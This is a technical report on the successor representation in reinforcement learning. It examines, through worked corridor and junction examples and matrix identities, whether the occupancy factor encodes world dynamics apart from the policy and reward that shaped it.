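# Policy Dependence of the Successor Representation: Can Its Occupancy Factor Be Read as World Knowledge Separate from Goals?

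## Value, occupancy and the successor representation

The successor representation (SR) is a method of prediction in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how an agent (an animal, a robot or a program) learns from rewards how to act. For each situation the agent may be in, the SR lists how often the agent can expect to visit every situation from then on, with sooner visits counting more than later ones. Multiplying each of these expected visit counts by the reward in that situation and adding the results gives an estimate of future reward. Dayan (1993) introduced the SR in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* so that situations leading to similar futures would have similar descriptions, and what an agent learned about one would carry over to the others. Engineers have since used the SR to build agents that switch between tasks, and neuroscientists have used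 it as a model of the hippocampus, a brain region that tracks an animal's location.

The estimate has two parts, expected visits and rewards. The expected visits seem to represent the agent's knowledge of the world, and the rewards its goals. Whether this interpretation holds depends on exactly what the definition of expected visits includes.

### States, policies and value

At each time step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state s'. The one-step model P(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. It describes only the world, because it covers what would happen after any action, including actions the agent never takes. The reward r(s) assigns a number to each state. The agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process if the next state depends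 only on the current state and action.

A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The value V^π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. Value therefore depends on both the state and the policy. For example, a room next to food has a higher value for an agent that will walk to the food than for one that will wander off.

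### Counting visits

The occupancy M^π(s,s') is the expected number of visits to s', each visit discounted by its delay, for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The table of all these numbers is the SR. Value then follows from

V^π(s) = Σ_s' M^π(s,s') r(s'), or in matrix form V^π = M^π r.

This only rearranges a sum. One first adds up the visits to each state and then multiplies by the reward for a visit, instead of adding up rewards in the order in which the agent meets them. If reward also depends on the action, the second factor is more complicated. In the version used in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017), it is the reward of each state averaged over the actions that the policy would take there.

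The world gets into M by way of the policy. In state s the agent takes action a with probability π(a|s), and the world then produces s' with probability P(s'|s,a). Summing over the actions gives

P^π(s,s') = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a),

which is the one-step model averaged over the policy's actions. Suppose that the left door of a room always leads to the kitchen and the right door always leads to the yard. An agent that goes left seven times in ten has 0.7 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the yard in that row of P^π. The doors are facts about the house, while the proportions are facts about the agent.

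Multiplying P^π by itself k times gives the probability of being in each state after k steps. Discounting these probabilities and adding them up gives the whole table at once:

M^π = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + … = (I − γP^π)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the agent's current visit. The series is the matrix version of the geometric series, and it converges because γ is less than 1. If the process never ends, every row of M adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or ten discounted visits when γ = 0.9. An agent that expects more discounted visits to one state must therefore expect fewer to the others combined.

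Suppose a corridor has three states, A, B and C. The agent always moves forward, and the episode ends after C. With γ = 0.9, the row of M for A is (1, 0.9, 0.81), the row for B is (0, 1, 0.9) and the row for C is (0, 0, 1). If C holds a reward of 10 and the other states hold none, the values of A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10. If the reward moves to B, the same M gives values of 9, 10 and 0.

Papers differ on whether to count the present state, but the choice makes no substantive difference. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) starts counting at the next state, so its formula subtracts the identity matrix.

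To choose between actions, an agent needs the occupancies that follow each of them. The state-action form, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses with the present state included, has one row for every pair of state and action. Writing 1[s = s'] for 1 when the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, the entries obey

M^π(s,a,s') = 1[s = s'] + γ Σ_s'' P(s''|s,a) M^π(s'',s'),

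and the value of the action is Q^π(s,a) = Σ_s' M^π(s,a,s') r(s'). This form frees the first action and only the first action. From the second step onward the agent follows π again, so a comparison of left with right is really a comparison of "left, and then as usual" with "right, and then as usual".

### From states to features

A table with an entry for every pair of states soon becomes too large to store, and in a continuous world one cannot write it down at all. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced states with features. A feature vector φ(s,a,s') describes a step from one state to the next, for instance whether the agent picked up food or touched a wall. Reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, where w is the vector of reward weights. The successor features ψ^π(s,a) are the expected discounted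 sums of the features, starting with action a in state s and following π afterwards. It follows that

Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w.

Successor features obey the same kind of recursion as M. The vector ψ^π(s,a) is the expected value of φ(s,a,s') + γψ^π(s',a'), where π chooses the next action a'. If there is one feature for each state, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise, ψ is a row of the state-action SR and w is the list of rewards. Because M and ψ have the same role in the two formulas, this report uses "occupancy factor" for both.

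Requiring reward to be a weighted sum of features excludes no reward function, as Barreto and colleagues point out, because one of the features can be the reward itself. But the entry of ψ for that feature is then the ordinary value function. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* describes an earlier method, deep successor reinforcement learning, that trains φ partly on how well it predicts reward. The separation of ψ from reward therefore depends on which features a person or training process chooses.

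### Learning the table

An agent need not know P to learn M. Russek and colleagues give the rule that follows from Dayan's formulation. After a move from s to s', the agent changes the whole row for s:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1_s + γM(s',·) − M(s,·)],

where 1_s is a row with 1 at state s and 0 elsewhere, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Each row moves toward the present state plus the discounted row of the next state. In the corridor, start with a table of zeros and let α be 1. After one trip each row contains only its own state. After the second trip the row for A is (1, 0.9, 0), and after the third it is (1, 0.9, 0.81), which is exact.

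The rule has the form of temporal-difference learning, the standard way of learning values from experience, in which an agent corrects each estimate using the estimate at the next step. The correction usually includes the reward just received. Here it includes a marker for a state instead, so the error that drives learning is an error in predicted visits. However, the next state s' is the one the agent reached by following its policy.

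### Between stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning has two older ways to obtain values. A model-free agent stores the values themselves, so it can act at once by looking them up, but when a reward moves, they are wrong until new experience corrects them state by state. A model-based agent stores the one-step model and the rewards, and computes values when it needs them. It can respond to a change in either, but the calculation is long. In value iteration, a common planning method, the number of operations in each sweep through the states is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

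Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, treat the SR as a third class beside these two. The agent makes long-range predictions in advance and stores them, then computes a state's value under any reward by multiplying them by the rewards and summing. The drawback is storage, since the table has as many entries as the square of the number of states. Janner (2021), in *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction*, contrasts the methods by when they look far ahead. A one-step model does so when it is used, whereas values and the SR do so during training. On this account, the SR differs from stored values because it predicts states.

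It is therefore natural to count the SR as some kind of model of the world, and several authors do. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places it and its descendants among "far-sighted dynamics models". Carvalho and colleagues call it a compilation of the transition matrix that discards the individual transitions. Janner's own label is "long-horizon, policy-dependent dynamics model", and the policy dependence makes it hard to read the SR as world knowledge separate from goals.

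### The claim that the two factors are separate

Barreto and colleagues describe successor features as a representation that "decouples the dynamics of the environment from the rewards", where the dynamics are the one-step model. Later papers use similar wording. Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, refer to "reward-independent successor features". George, de Cothi and colleagues, in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, write that "information about available transitions can be learnt independently of rewards", and link this to older theories that the hippocampus represents space independently of the animal's goal. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, state the separation most plainly. They propose to "factor the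 dynamics of the environment from the goals", with the SR as the dynamics and the reward function as the goals.

There are good reasons for this view. Reward appears in neither the formula for M nor the rule for learning it, so an agent can learn M before anyone has placed a reward in the world. Grimm and colleagues train their agents this way, with no external reward in the first stage. Fitting w to observed rewards is then an ordinary regression problem, which leaves M unchanged. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes the advantage as being able to relearn one factor when it changes and leave the other intact. In its strongest form, the claim is that the occupancy factor contains only what the agent knows about the world, and that the reward weights contain everything about its goal.

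This is partly right. If the reward changes from r to r' while the policy stays fixed, the table M^π stays the same, because it depends on P, π and γ. The new value is therefore M^π r', and the agent needs no further experience of how states follow one another. Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, write that "for a fixed policy only the reward function needs to be relearned". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, attaches the same condition. The corridor meets it trivially, because an agent that can only walk forward has no other policy.

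But M^π r' is only the value of keeping policy π after the rewards change to r', which is usually less than the agent could obtain by changing its policy. Carvalho and colleagues call the values computed just after a change of reward "a good first guess" because the policy still needs updating. Once the agent updates it, the stored M^π describes a policy the agent no longer follows. In a trained agent, that old policy was also normally learned from earlier rewards.

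The mathematics in these papers is correct, and most of them mention the policy somewhere. Rangarajan and Rao note that M depends on the policy used to explore. Barreto and colleagues write accurately that successor features "summarize the dynamics induced by π in a given environment", but in the next sentence they make a stronger claim by treating the same object as the dynamics of the decision process. *CrossBFM* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, is more careful and describes the first factor as capturing "how the policy moves" and the second as capturing how much reward it gains. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) try to separate the dynamics from both the task and the policy as far as possible, and so treat the policy as a third thing to separate. The dispute is over how much one may read into the first factor once an agent has learned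 it.

Reading the two factors loosely as knowledge and goal does little harm when the aim is to reuse old learning on new tasks, as it was for Barreto and colleagues. They combine the successor features of several policies and prove that the resulting policy is no worse than the best of them, apart from approximation errors. The loose reading matters more when diagnosing an agent. Suppose a delivery robot keeps leaving parcels at the wrong door. It may wrongly expect the east corridor to end at the correct door, or it may have learned the building correctly but attached its reward to the wrong door. The behavior can be identical, but the remedies are different, and applying the wrong one can make matters worse. In the second case, more navigation practice would only make the robot more reliable at reaching the wrong door. If the two factors really were knowledge and goal, one could compare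 the robot's occupancy factor with the building and its reward weights with its instructions to see which was at fault.

Barreto and colleagues say that the agent's goal is essentially what distinguishes tasks with different reward weights, and they give the example of an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry. But in another of their examples, the weights are the market prices of goods that the agent makes and sells, and prices are facts about the world. The diagnosis depends still more on whether the occupancy factor, M, is knowledge of the world alone. If an agent's past goals have affected its expected visits, a strange entry in M need not be an error about the building.

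## How the reward enters the occupancy prediction

An agent's past goals affect its expected visits through its policy. The formula M^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ has no reward term, but P^π depends on the policy, which a trained agent has usually learned from reward. Two agents trained in the same world on different rewards can therefore learn different occupancy tables, each correct for its own agent's policy.

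### From reward to policy to occupancy

Many reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by alternating between two steps, policy evaluation and policy improvement (Barreto et al.). In evaluation, the agent estimates the value of each action in each state, assuming it will follow its present policy afterwards. In improvement, it switches to the highest-valued action in every state. The new policy is at least as good as the old one. The agent then evaluates the new policy, and under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to an optimal policy.

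An agent with an SR evaluates its policy by multiplying occupancies by rewards to get values. These values determine which actions the agent now prefers, which gives a new policy π. Averaging the one-step model over the new π gives a new P^π, which in turn gives a new M. Reward is not used directly to calculate P^π or M, but it affects both through π.

The junction example has only five states, so its numbers are easy to follow. In state A the agent can enter, which leads to B, or stay out, which leads to C. In B, action x leads to X and action y leads to Y. The episode ends at C, X or Y. The reward is 10 at X, 5 at C and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor is 0.9.

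Suppose the agent begins by choosing at random. After "enter", its expected discounted visits are 1 to A, 0.9 to B, and 0.405 each to X and Y, so entering is worth 4.05. Staying out is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. In B, action x is worth 9 and action y is worth 0. After the first round of improvement, the agent therefore stays out when in A and chooses x when in B.

The agent now evaluates this new policy. Because it would take x if it reached B, the occupancies after "enter" are A 1, B 0.9, X 0.81 and Y 0. Entering is worth 8.1, which is more than 4.5, so the second round of improvement makes the agent enter. Further rounds change nothing. Between the two evaluations, the entry for X doubled and the entry for Y fell to zero, although each action still led to the same place as before. Only the agent's choice in B had changed, and it changed because X held 10 and Y held nothing.

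### Swapping two rewards

If the rewards of X and Y are now swapped and the agent is told the new values, its reward factor is exactly right, and any knowledge it has of where each action leads is still correct. But with the old occupancies, entering is worth 0.81 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0 and staying out is still worth 4.5, so the agent stays out, even though entering would be worth 8.1 if it then took y.

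| Choice in B | Occupancies after "enter" (A, B, X, Y) | Value of entering, X = 10, Y = 0 | Value of entering, X = 0, Y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1, 0.9, 0.405, 0.405 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| x | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| y | 1, 0.9, 0, 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 |

The agent makes the mistake only in A. If it started in B, its stored occupancies would correctly give y a value of 9 and x a value of 0, because no choices remain after B. But the entries for "enter" reflect a later choice that the agent would no longer make. A test like this, in which a new reward changes the best action at a later state, is called a policy revaluation. The policy behind the stored occupancies is called the cached policy. More generally, as Russek and colleagues explain, if the cached policy almost never takes some action, the values of all earlier states leave out the rewards beyond that action.

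*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* repeats the claim that an agent can relearn one factor "while the other term remains intact". In the junction example, the agent makes the wrong choice after the swap because the occupancy term remains intact. Ordinary practice will not correct this, because the entries for "enter" change only when the agent enters, and it has stopped entering. The agent needs to enter at least once, even though that is apparently the worse action.

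A second agent that had trained with the swapped rewards from the start would make the predictions in the last row of the table. It lives in the same world as the first agent, and both predict correctly. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar example. Their two decision problems have the same transitions but give different rewards for two of them. This changes the best action at one state, and therefore the successor features of the state before it. They used the example to explain why, as they moved a goal around the corners of a grid, the error in the predicted features kept rising and falling even though the agent soon found nearly the best route each time. The agent was relearning its features for each new policy. They concluded that the representation is "not transferrable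 between optimal policies".

Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, measured the change directly. Their agents learned to reach one goal in a grid of four connected rooms, and then a second goal from the same starting point, with the walls and doors unchanged. They compared each agent's SR after it mastered the first goal with its SR after it mastered the second, and found a "drastic reorganisation". A variant of the SR that also predicts over longer courses of action changed significantly less. Each agent began the second task with the SR it had learned on the first, and anything that remained of it would have made the two SRs more alike, so the comparison may understate the difference.

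### How far two tables can differ

An exact formula connects the difference between two tables to the difference between the policies. Take two policies, π and π', in the same world. The inverses of their tables are I − γP^π and I − γP^π', and subtracting the first from the second gives

(M^π')⁻¹ − (M^π)⁻¹ = γ(P^π − P^π').

Multiplying both sides by M^π on the left and by M^π' on the right turns the left side into M^π − M^π', so that

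M^π − M^π' = γ M^π (P^π − P^π') M^π'.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives the same identity to bound how much a change of policy can alter an agent's performance. The left factor counts how often an agent following π visits each state. The middle factor gives the difference between the two policies' next-state probabilities at that state. The right factor counts the visits that follow under π'.

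In the junction example, suppose both policies enter from A, but π takes x in B and π' takes y. They differ only in B, where the middle factor is +1 for X and −1 for Y. Starting from A, the agent visits B 0.9 times, and starting from X or Y, it visits that state once. The difference in the entry for X is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.81, and in the entry for Y it is −0.81, as in the table above. The effect of a difference between policies is proportional to how often the agent visits the state where they differ. If both policies stayed out in A, the agent would never visit B from A, and the state row for A would be the same under both, whatever they did in B.

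The choice in B also matters more when its consequences last. Suppose that X and Y no longer end the episode, and that the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. The discounted visits to X are then 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1, so the choice makes ten times as much difference as before. With γ = 0.99, the total is about 98.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* puts these two influences into one bound. Multiplying a row of M by 1 − γ turns it into a probability distribution over states, the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each. Measure the disagreement between two policies in a state by half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, so that 0 means the same probabilities and 1 means no action in common. The sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions is then at most

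2γ/(1 − γ) × (average disagreement over the states that π visits).

If the agent can never leave X or Y, this bound is exact for the junction example. The agent spends a share of 0.09 of its discounted time in B, where the disagreement is 1, so the bound is 18 × 0.09 = 1.62. The shares of X and Y each change by 0.81, for a total of 1.62. For γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so two policies that disagree on about one visit in a hundred could spend their time in entirely different places without violating the bound. Whether they do depends on the environment. For example, a single different turn has little effect on occupancy in a room where every path soon leads back to the middle.

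The identity also shows when changing the reward leaves M unchanged. Both tables have inverses, so if γ is above zero, they are equal only if P^π and P^π' are equal. These can be equal because the agent has no real choice, as in the corridor or in a junction where x and y lead to the same room. They can also be equal because the new reward doesn't change the best policy. Raising C from 5 to 8 makes staying out worth 7.2, still less than 8.1, so an agent that trains with either reward ends up with the same policy and the same M. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy either.

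Even very large added rewards can cancel out and leave the best policy unchanged. *Constrained Policy Optimization* restates a known result of this kind about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Each state has a rating, and at each step the agent receives an extra reward equal to γ times the rating of the state it enters minus the rating of the state it leaves. With γ = 0.9, if B has a rating of 20 and every other state has a rating of 0, the agent gains 18 on entering B and loses 20 on leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 18, so the total is zero.

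This holds for agents that always take the best action. Many agents favor better actions but sometimes take worse ones, so the size of the rewards also matters. Suppose the agent takes x in B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/3)), where d is the value of x minus the value of y. With the original rewards, d is 9 and the agent takes x about 95% of the time. If all rewards are halved, d is 4.5 and this falls to about 82%. The occupancy of X after "enter" drops from 0.77 to 0.66, although the best policy does not change.

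Successor features can fail to reflect a change of policy that a full table would show. If the only feature is "has gone past the junction", equal to 1 in both X and Y, then ψ for entering is the same whether the agent takes x or y. But then no reward weight can make X worth more than Y. Value is ψ·w, so if any w gives two policies different values, their successor features must also differ.

### The target, the data and the features

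Reward can affect a learned occupancy factor in three ways. The correct values of M depend on the policy, the policy determines which data the agent collects, and a designer may train the features to predict reward. Only the first applies in the junction example, where the features are fixed and the agent's predictions for its policy are exact. More data or better features would not have helped the agent after the swap.

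Computing M instead of learning it would not remove its dependence on reward either. Russek and colleagues consider an agent that stores the one-step model and its own past action probabilities, and recalculates M from them before each decision. When a passage closes, M adjusts at once, but it still predicts occupancies under the old policy. To compute M for the best policy, the agent would need the rewards to find the best action in each state, so the rewards would be an input to M.

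No fixed table of occupancies can avoid this. The best value obtainable from A is the largest of 0.9C, 0.81X and 0.81Y, where the letters stand for the rewards of the three final states. With a reward of 1 at either X or Y alone, the best value is 0.81. With a reward of 1 at both, it is still 0.81, because the agent can reach only one of them. Any fixed table that gave the right value in both single-reward cases would give 1.62 when both states are rewarded. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that successor features do not directly yield the best policy for an arbitrary new reward.

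Some learning rules use the reward explicitly. The rule described earlier moves each row toward the row for the state that the agent reached next. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that moves ψ toward the successor features of the action with the highest ψ·w in the next state. The reward weights therefore help set the target for ψ. Russek and colleagues apply the same idea to remembered moves. After the swap in the junction example, an agent with a learning rate of 1 could replay its old move from A to B once. Since y is now the best action in B, the occupancies after "enter" would change from X 0.81 and Y 0 to X 0 and Y 0.81. The agent would now enter, although it has learned nothing new about where its actions lead. Dependence on reward is useful here because it keeps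 the predictions consistent with what the agent would do.

Without such an update, the table still encodes earlier rewards through the old policy, as Madarasz (2019) points out in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*. Evidence from successful reuse calls for the same caution. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that the policies in one experiment came from earlier task rewards, so the experiment isolates a way of transferring knowledge "without establishing reward-independent acquisition".

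The data an agent collects are a separate influence, and they affect one-step models too. An agent that has settled on entering and taking x no longer learns anything about y, so if someone reroutes y to C, neither its SR nor its one-step model will change. If the agent tries every action often enough, however, its estimate of P(s'|s,a) approaches the truth whatever policy it used to collect the data. An SR learned by the ordinary rule approaches M^π for the policy that collected the data. The one-step model has this advantage only if it tracks actions. An agent that merely counts which state follows which is estimating P^π, so its one-step predictions also depend on its policy.

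*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, a study of a brain region next to the hippocampus, applies the SR learning rule to the recorded paths of real rodents. Rodents like to run along walls and linger near corners, and the successor features extended along the walls and into the corners. The shape of the enclosure alone does not explain this, because an animal with other habits would have produced other features in the same enclosure. The policy can therefore come from any regular habit, even if the experimenter has not set a reward.

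Policy dependence and the effect of the data often occur together. Yu and Lengyel's agents always started from the same place, so a new goal changed both the correct table and the parts of it that the agents practiced. The two effects can also reinforce each other during training. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues describe a circle in which the features determine the successor features, which determine the agent's behavior, which determines the data for learning the features. They found that learning the features and successor features at the same time could be unstable.

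Reward enters most directly through the training of the features, for a practical reason. When an agent sees only images, a neural network has to learn the features φ along with the successor features ψ. The usual training error compares ψ for the present step with φ + γψ for the next. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* that a network can bring this error to zero without learning to tell states apart. With γ = 0.9, for example, it can output 1 for every feature and 10 for every successor feature, whatever the image, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

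Chua and colleagues instead train φ and ψ on value. They train ψ·w to match the reward just received plus γ times the highest ψ·w available in the next state, and use a separate error to fit w to the rewards with φ held fixed. Constant outputs no longer minimize the error, because rewards differ between states, but every correction to ψ now depends on reward. Chua and colleagues argue that the method still produces true successor features. For any single w, however, the error depends on ψ only through ψ·w. If w is (1, 0), the second entry of ψ can take any value without affecting the error, so minimizing the error does not ensure that this entry is a correct prediction.

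Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, still train with the same two errors, but in worlds that change gradually. Examples include rooms whose floor becomes more and less slippery and simulated bodies whose mass drifts. They expect φ and ψ to absorb most of the change in the world, while w predicts reward. Reward therefore helps train the factor that is supposed to track changes in the world.

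Barreto, Borsa and colleagues used the reward functions of their training tasks as the features. This made learning more stable, and their agents found good policies for new tasks almost at once. But the resulting successor features are, in their words, "nothing but ordinary action-value functions".

They also describe a case in which the policy changes but the features do not. Their agents were trained to move around a room and collect objects for positive rewards. If all those rewards became negative, the features could still express the same set of tasks, because the weights can have either sign. But the best policy in every training task would be to stand still, so the successor features would be those of an agent that collects nothing.

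## What an occupancy prediction reveals about the world and about the goal

Although reward shapes an occupancy table, the table may still contain everything an agent needs to know about the world. Two agents in the same building can have different tables, but an engineer who can undo the effect of each agent's policy might recover the same floor plan from both. Whether the engineer can recover it depends on the information in the tables, not on how the agents use them.

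### Recovering the transitions

Since M^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹, inverting the table gives (M^π)⁻¹ = I − γP^π, and therefore

P^π = (I − (M^π)⁻¹)/γ.

An exact table of long-run visits thus determines the probability of every one-step transition under the policy. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* for finite state spaces and for many continuous ones. The formula requires γ to be above zero, because at γ = 0, M is the identity matrix in every world and contains no information about the transitions.

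The result is P^π, which averages the one-step model over the policy's actions. If the agent in the junction example chooses at random in B, the recovered row for B is 0.5 for X and 0.5 for Y. The row would be the same if x led to Y and y led to X, or if each action led to X or Y at random, so one cannot tell from the state table which of these three worlds the agent is in.

The state-action table keeps the actions apart. Written one row at a time, its recursion is

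M^π(s,a,·) = e_s + γ P(·|s,a) M^π,

where e_s is a row with 1 at state s and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting e_s, multiplying on the right by the inverse of M^π and dividing by γ gives

P(·|s,a) = (M^π(s,a,·) − e_s)(M^π)⁻¹/γ.

Lehnert and Littman (2019) derive both formulas in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The second also requires the state table M^π, which anyone who knows the policy can compute by averaging the state-action rows: M^π(s,·) = Σ_a π(a|s) M^π(s,a,·).

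Suppose the junction agent's policy is to enter and then take x. The row for "enter" is A 1, B 0.9, X 0.81. Subtracting the present visit leaves B 0.9 and X 0.81. Under this policy, 0.9 visits to B lead to exactly 0.81 visits to X, so multiplying by the inverse cancels the entry for X and leaves B 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 gives a probability of 1 for B, which is correct. If the policy is instead to enter and then take y, the row for "enter" has 0.81 at Y rather than X, but the same calculation gives a probability of 1 for B.

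The best defense of reading the occupancy factor as world knowledge is that the formula recovers the same one-step model from both agents' tables, even though the agents learned from different rewards and their tables differ. The formula's only other inputs are the discount factor and the policy, so every fact about the doors must have come from the table.

A still larger table lets us recover both the one-step model and the policy, so we don't need to know the policy separately. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) uses occupancies of state-action pairs, starting from each pair. The one-step matrix behind this table has entries p(s'|s,a)π(a'|s'), the probability of moving to s' and then choosing a' there. The paper proves that the table is invertible, so we can recover these entries too. Summing them over a' gives the one-step model, and dividing each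 entry by that sum gives the policy in every state that the agent can reach.

### When the recovery fails

The formulas assume that every row is correct, but an agent learns the row for an action only by taking it. If the junction agent always takes x in B, its row for y stays at its starting value. If that row started as all zeros, the formula gives a probability of −1.11 for moving from B to B, which is obviously wrong. If the row started with one visit to B and none to any other state, the formula gives zero for every next state. Those zeros would be correct for an action that ends the episode, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that y does so.

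With a state table, the agent need not have made an error. Under the policy "enter, then x", the row for B (B 1, X 0.9) is exactly right, and it would be just as right if y led to Y, to C or back to A. More practice with the same policy would teach the agent nothing about where y leads.

The engineer also needs the policy the table describes, which may differ from the one the agent would follow now. After the rewards of X and Y are swapped, the junction agent would choose y if it were in B, but its row for "enter" is still based on x. An engineer who builds M^π using y gets, for "enter", a probability of 1 for B, 0.9 for X and −0.9 for Y. The engineer can spot the mistake here from the negative number, but in a large table with many small errors, it could be hard to tell whether they come from using the wrong policy or from imperfect learning.

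Small errors in M can become large errors in the recovered transitions. For example, if a robot switches between two rooms at every step and γ = 0.9, its expected discounted visits are 5.26 to the room it is in and 4.74 to the other. If it has learned 5.31 and 4.69 instead, each entry is off by about 1%, but the formula gives a 16% chance of staying in the same room, when the true chance is zero. With γ = 0.99, the correct entries are 50.25 and 49.75, and 1% errors in the same directions give a 67% chance of staying.

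Recovering the one-step transition probabilities P^π from a learned occupancy table M^π is sensitive to error, because very different movements can produce similar long-run totals. A small error E in M^π produces an error of approximately (M^π)⁻¹E(M^π)⁻¹/γ in P^π. If the error in each row of M^π adds up to at most ε in absolute value, the error in each row of P^π adds up to at most about ε(1 + γ)²/γ, or roughly 4ε when γ is near 1. But each row of M^π adds up to 1/(1 − γ) and each row of P^π adds up to only 1, so an error that is small compared with a row of M^π can be large compared with a row of P^π. Wiltzer and colleagues note that errors also accumulate in the other direction, when one simulates a long future from a learned one-step model, which is a reason to learn long-run visits directly.

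Successor features usually contain less information than a full table. Let Φ be the matrix with one row of features for each state, and Ψ the matrix of successor features, so that Ψ = M^πΦ. The recursion gives

P^πΨ = (Ψ − Φ)/γ.

With 100 states and 10 features, each row of P^π has 100 unknown probabilities but only 10 equations, plus the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, so many transition matrices can fit. Recovering M requires the states' features to be linearly independent, meaning that no state's features are a weighted sum of the others'. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) faced this problem when they converted the successor features of simulated agents back into occupancies in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. The conversion was exact when each state had its own feature. For agents that saw images, they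 had to look for features with as little correlation as possible.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same kind of ambiguity more generally. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same value updates. Adding policies and functions constrains the set of equivalent models until only the true one remains. Successor features for one policy provide only a few of these constraints. Grimm considers the ambiguity useful because an agent with limited capacity can choose a simpler model that still supports good planning.

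Lehnert and Littman give an example where the lost information doesn't matter. In a grid of nine squares, the agent receives a reward for entering the right-hand column, and its representation records only which column it is in. The row can't be recovered from this representation, but a model of the three columns still predicts the reward for any sequence of moves. If the reward later depended on the row, losing the row would matter.

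Merging states can also make a one-step model depend on the policy. Lehnert and Littman point out that transition probabilities between merged states depend on how often the agent visits each original state. In the three-state corridor, suppose A and B are merged because they have the same features. An agent that always starts in A leaves the merged state on half of its steps from there, while one that always starts in B leaves on every step.

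### Inferring the goal

If the world's transitions are known, the table reveals the policy. The recovered row of P^π is an average of the rows P(·|s,a), weighted by the policy's action probabilities. In the junction example, B leads to X with probability 1 and only action x leads to X, so the agent must take x at B. The weights are ambiguous if two actions have the same consequences, but then the choice between them doesn't affect which states the agent visits.

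The policy in turn limits what the goal could be. Inferring rewards from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The values under the policy are M^π r. If the agent takes action a once and then returns to its policy, the expected value of the next state is given by P^a M^π r, where P^a is the matrix of transitions after action a. The policy is optimal if no such change is an improvement in any state, that is, if

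(P^π − P^a) M^π r ≥ 0 for every action a,

with one inequality for each state. The occupancy table is therefore part of the test for which goals fit.

In the junction example, M gives B a value of r_B + 0.9r_X, and the values of C, X and Y are their own rewards. Taking x in B is optimal if r_X ≥ r_Y. Going from A to B is optimal if r_B + 0.9r_X ≥ r_C. The actual rewards of 10 at X, 5 at C and 0 elsewhere satisfy both conditions.

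Many other rewards satisfy them too. The reward at X could be 0 if the reward at B were 100. The rewards could be −1 at X, −5 at C and −10 at Y, and the agent would then be avoiding harm rather than seeking anything. The reward at A could be any number, because the agent collects it whatever it does next. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every policy optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes only how the goal is written and leaves the best policies the same in every environment. The second arises when other rewards fit the agent's behavior only because its environment never gave it a choice that would distinguish them. They show that an experimenter who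 can change the environment freely can remove the second kind with a few well-chosen tests. For instance, rerouting x to C in the junction example would show whether the agent prefers C or Y.

The result about adding a constant assumes that the process never ends. In the junction example, entering leads to two more rewards before the episode ends, while staying out leads to one. Adding −5 to every reward makes entering worth less than staying out, so the best policy changes. A constant negative reward would also favor staying out, because that route is shorter, so it cannot explain why the agent enters.

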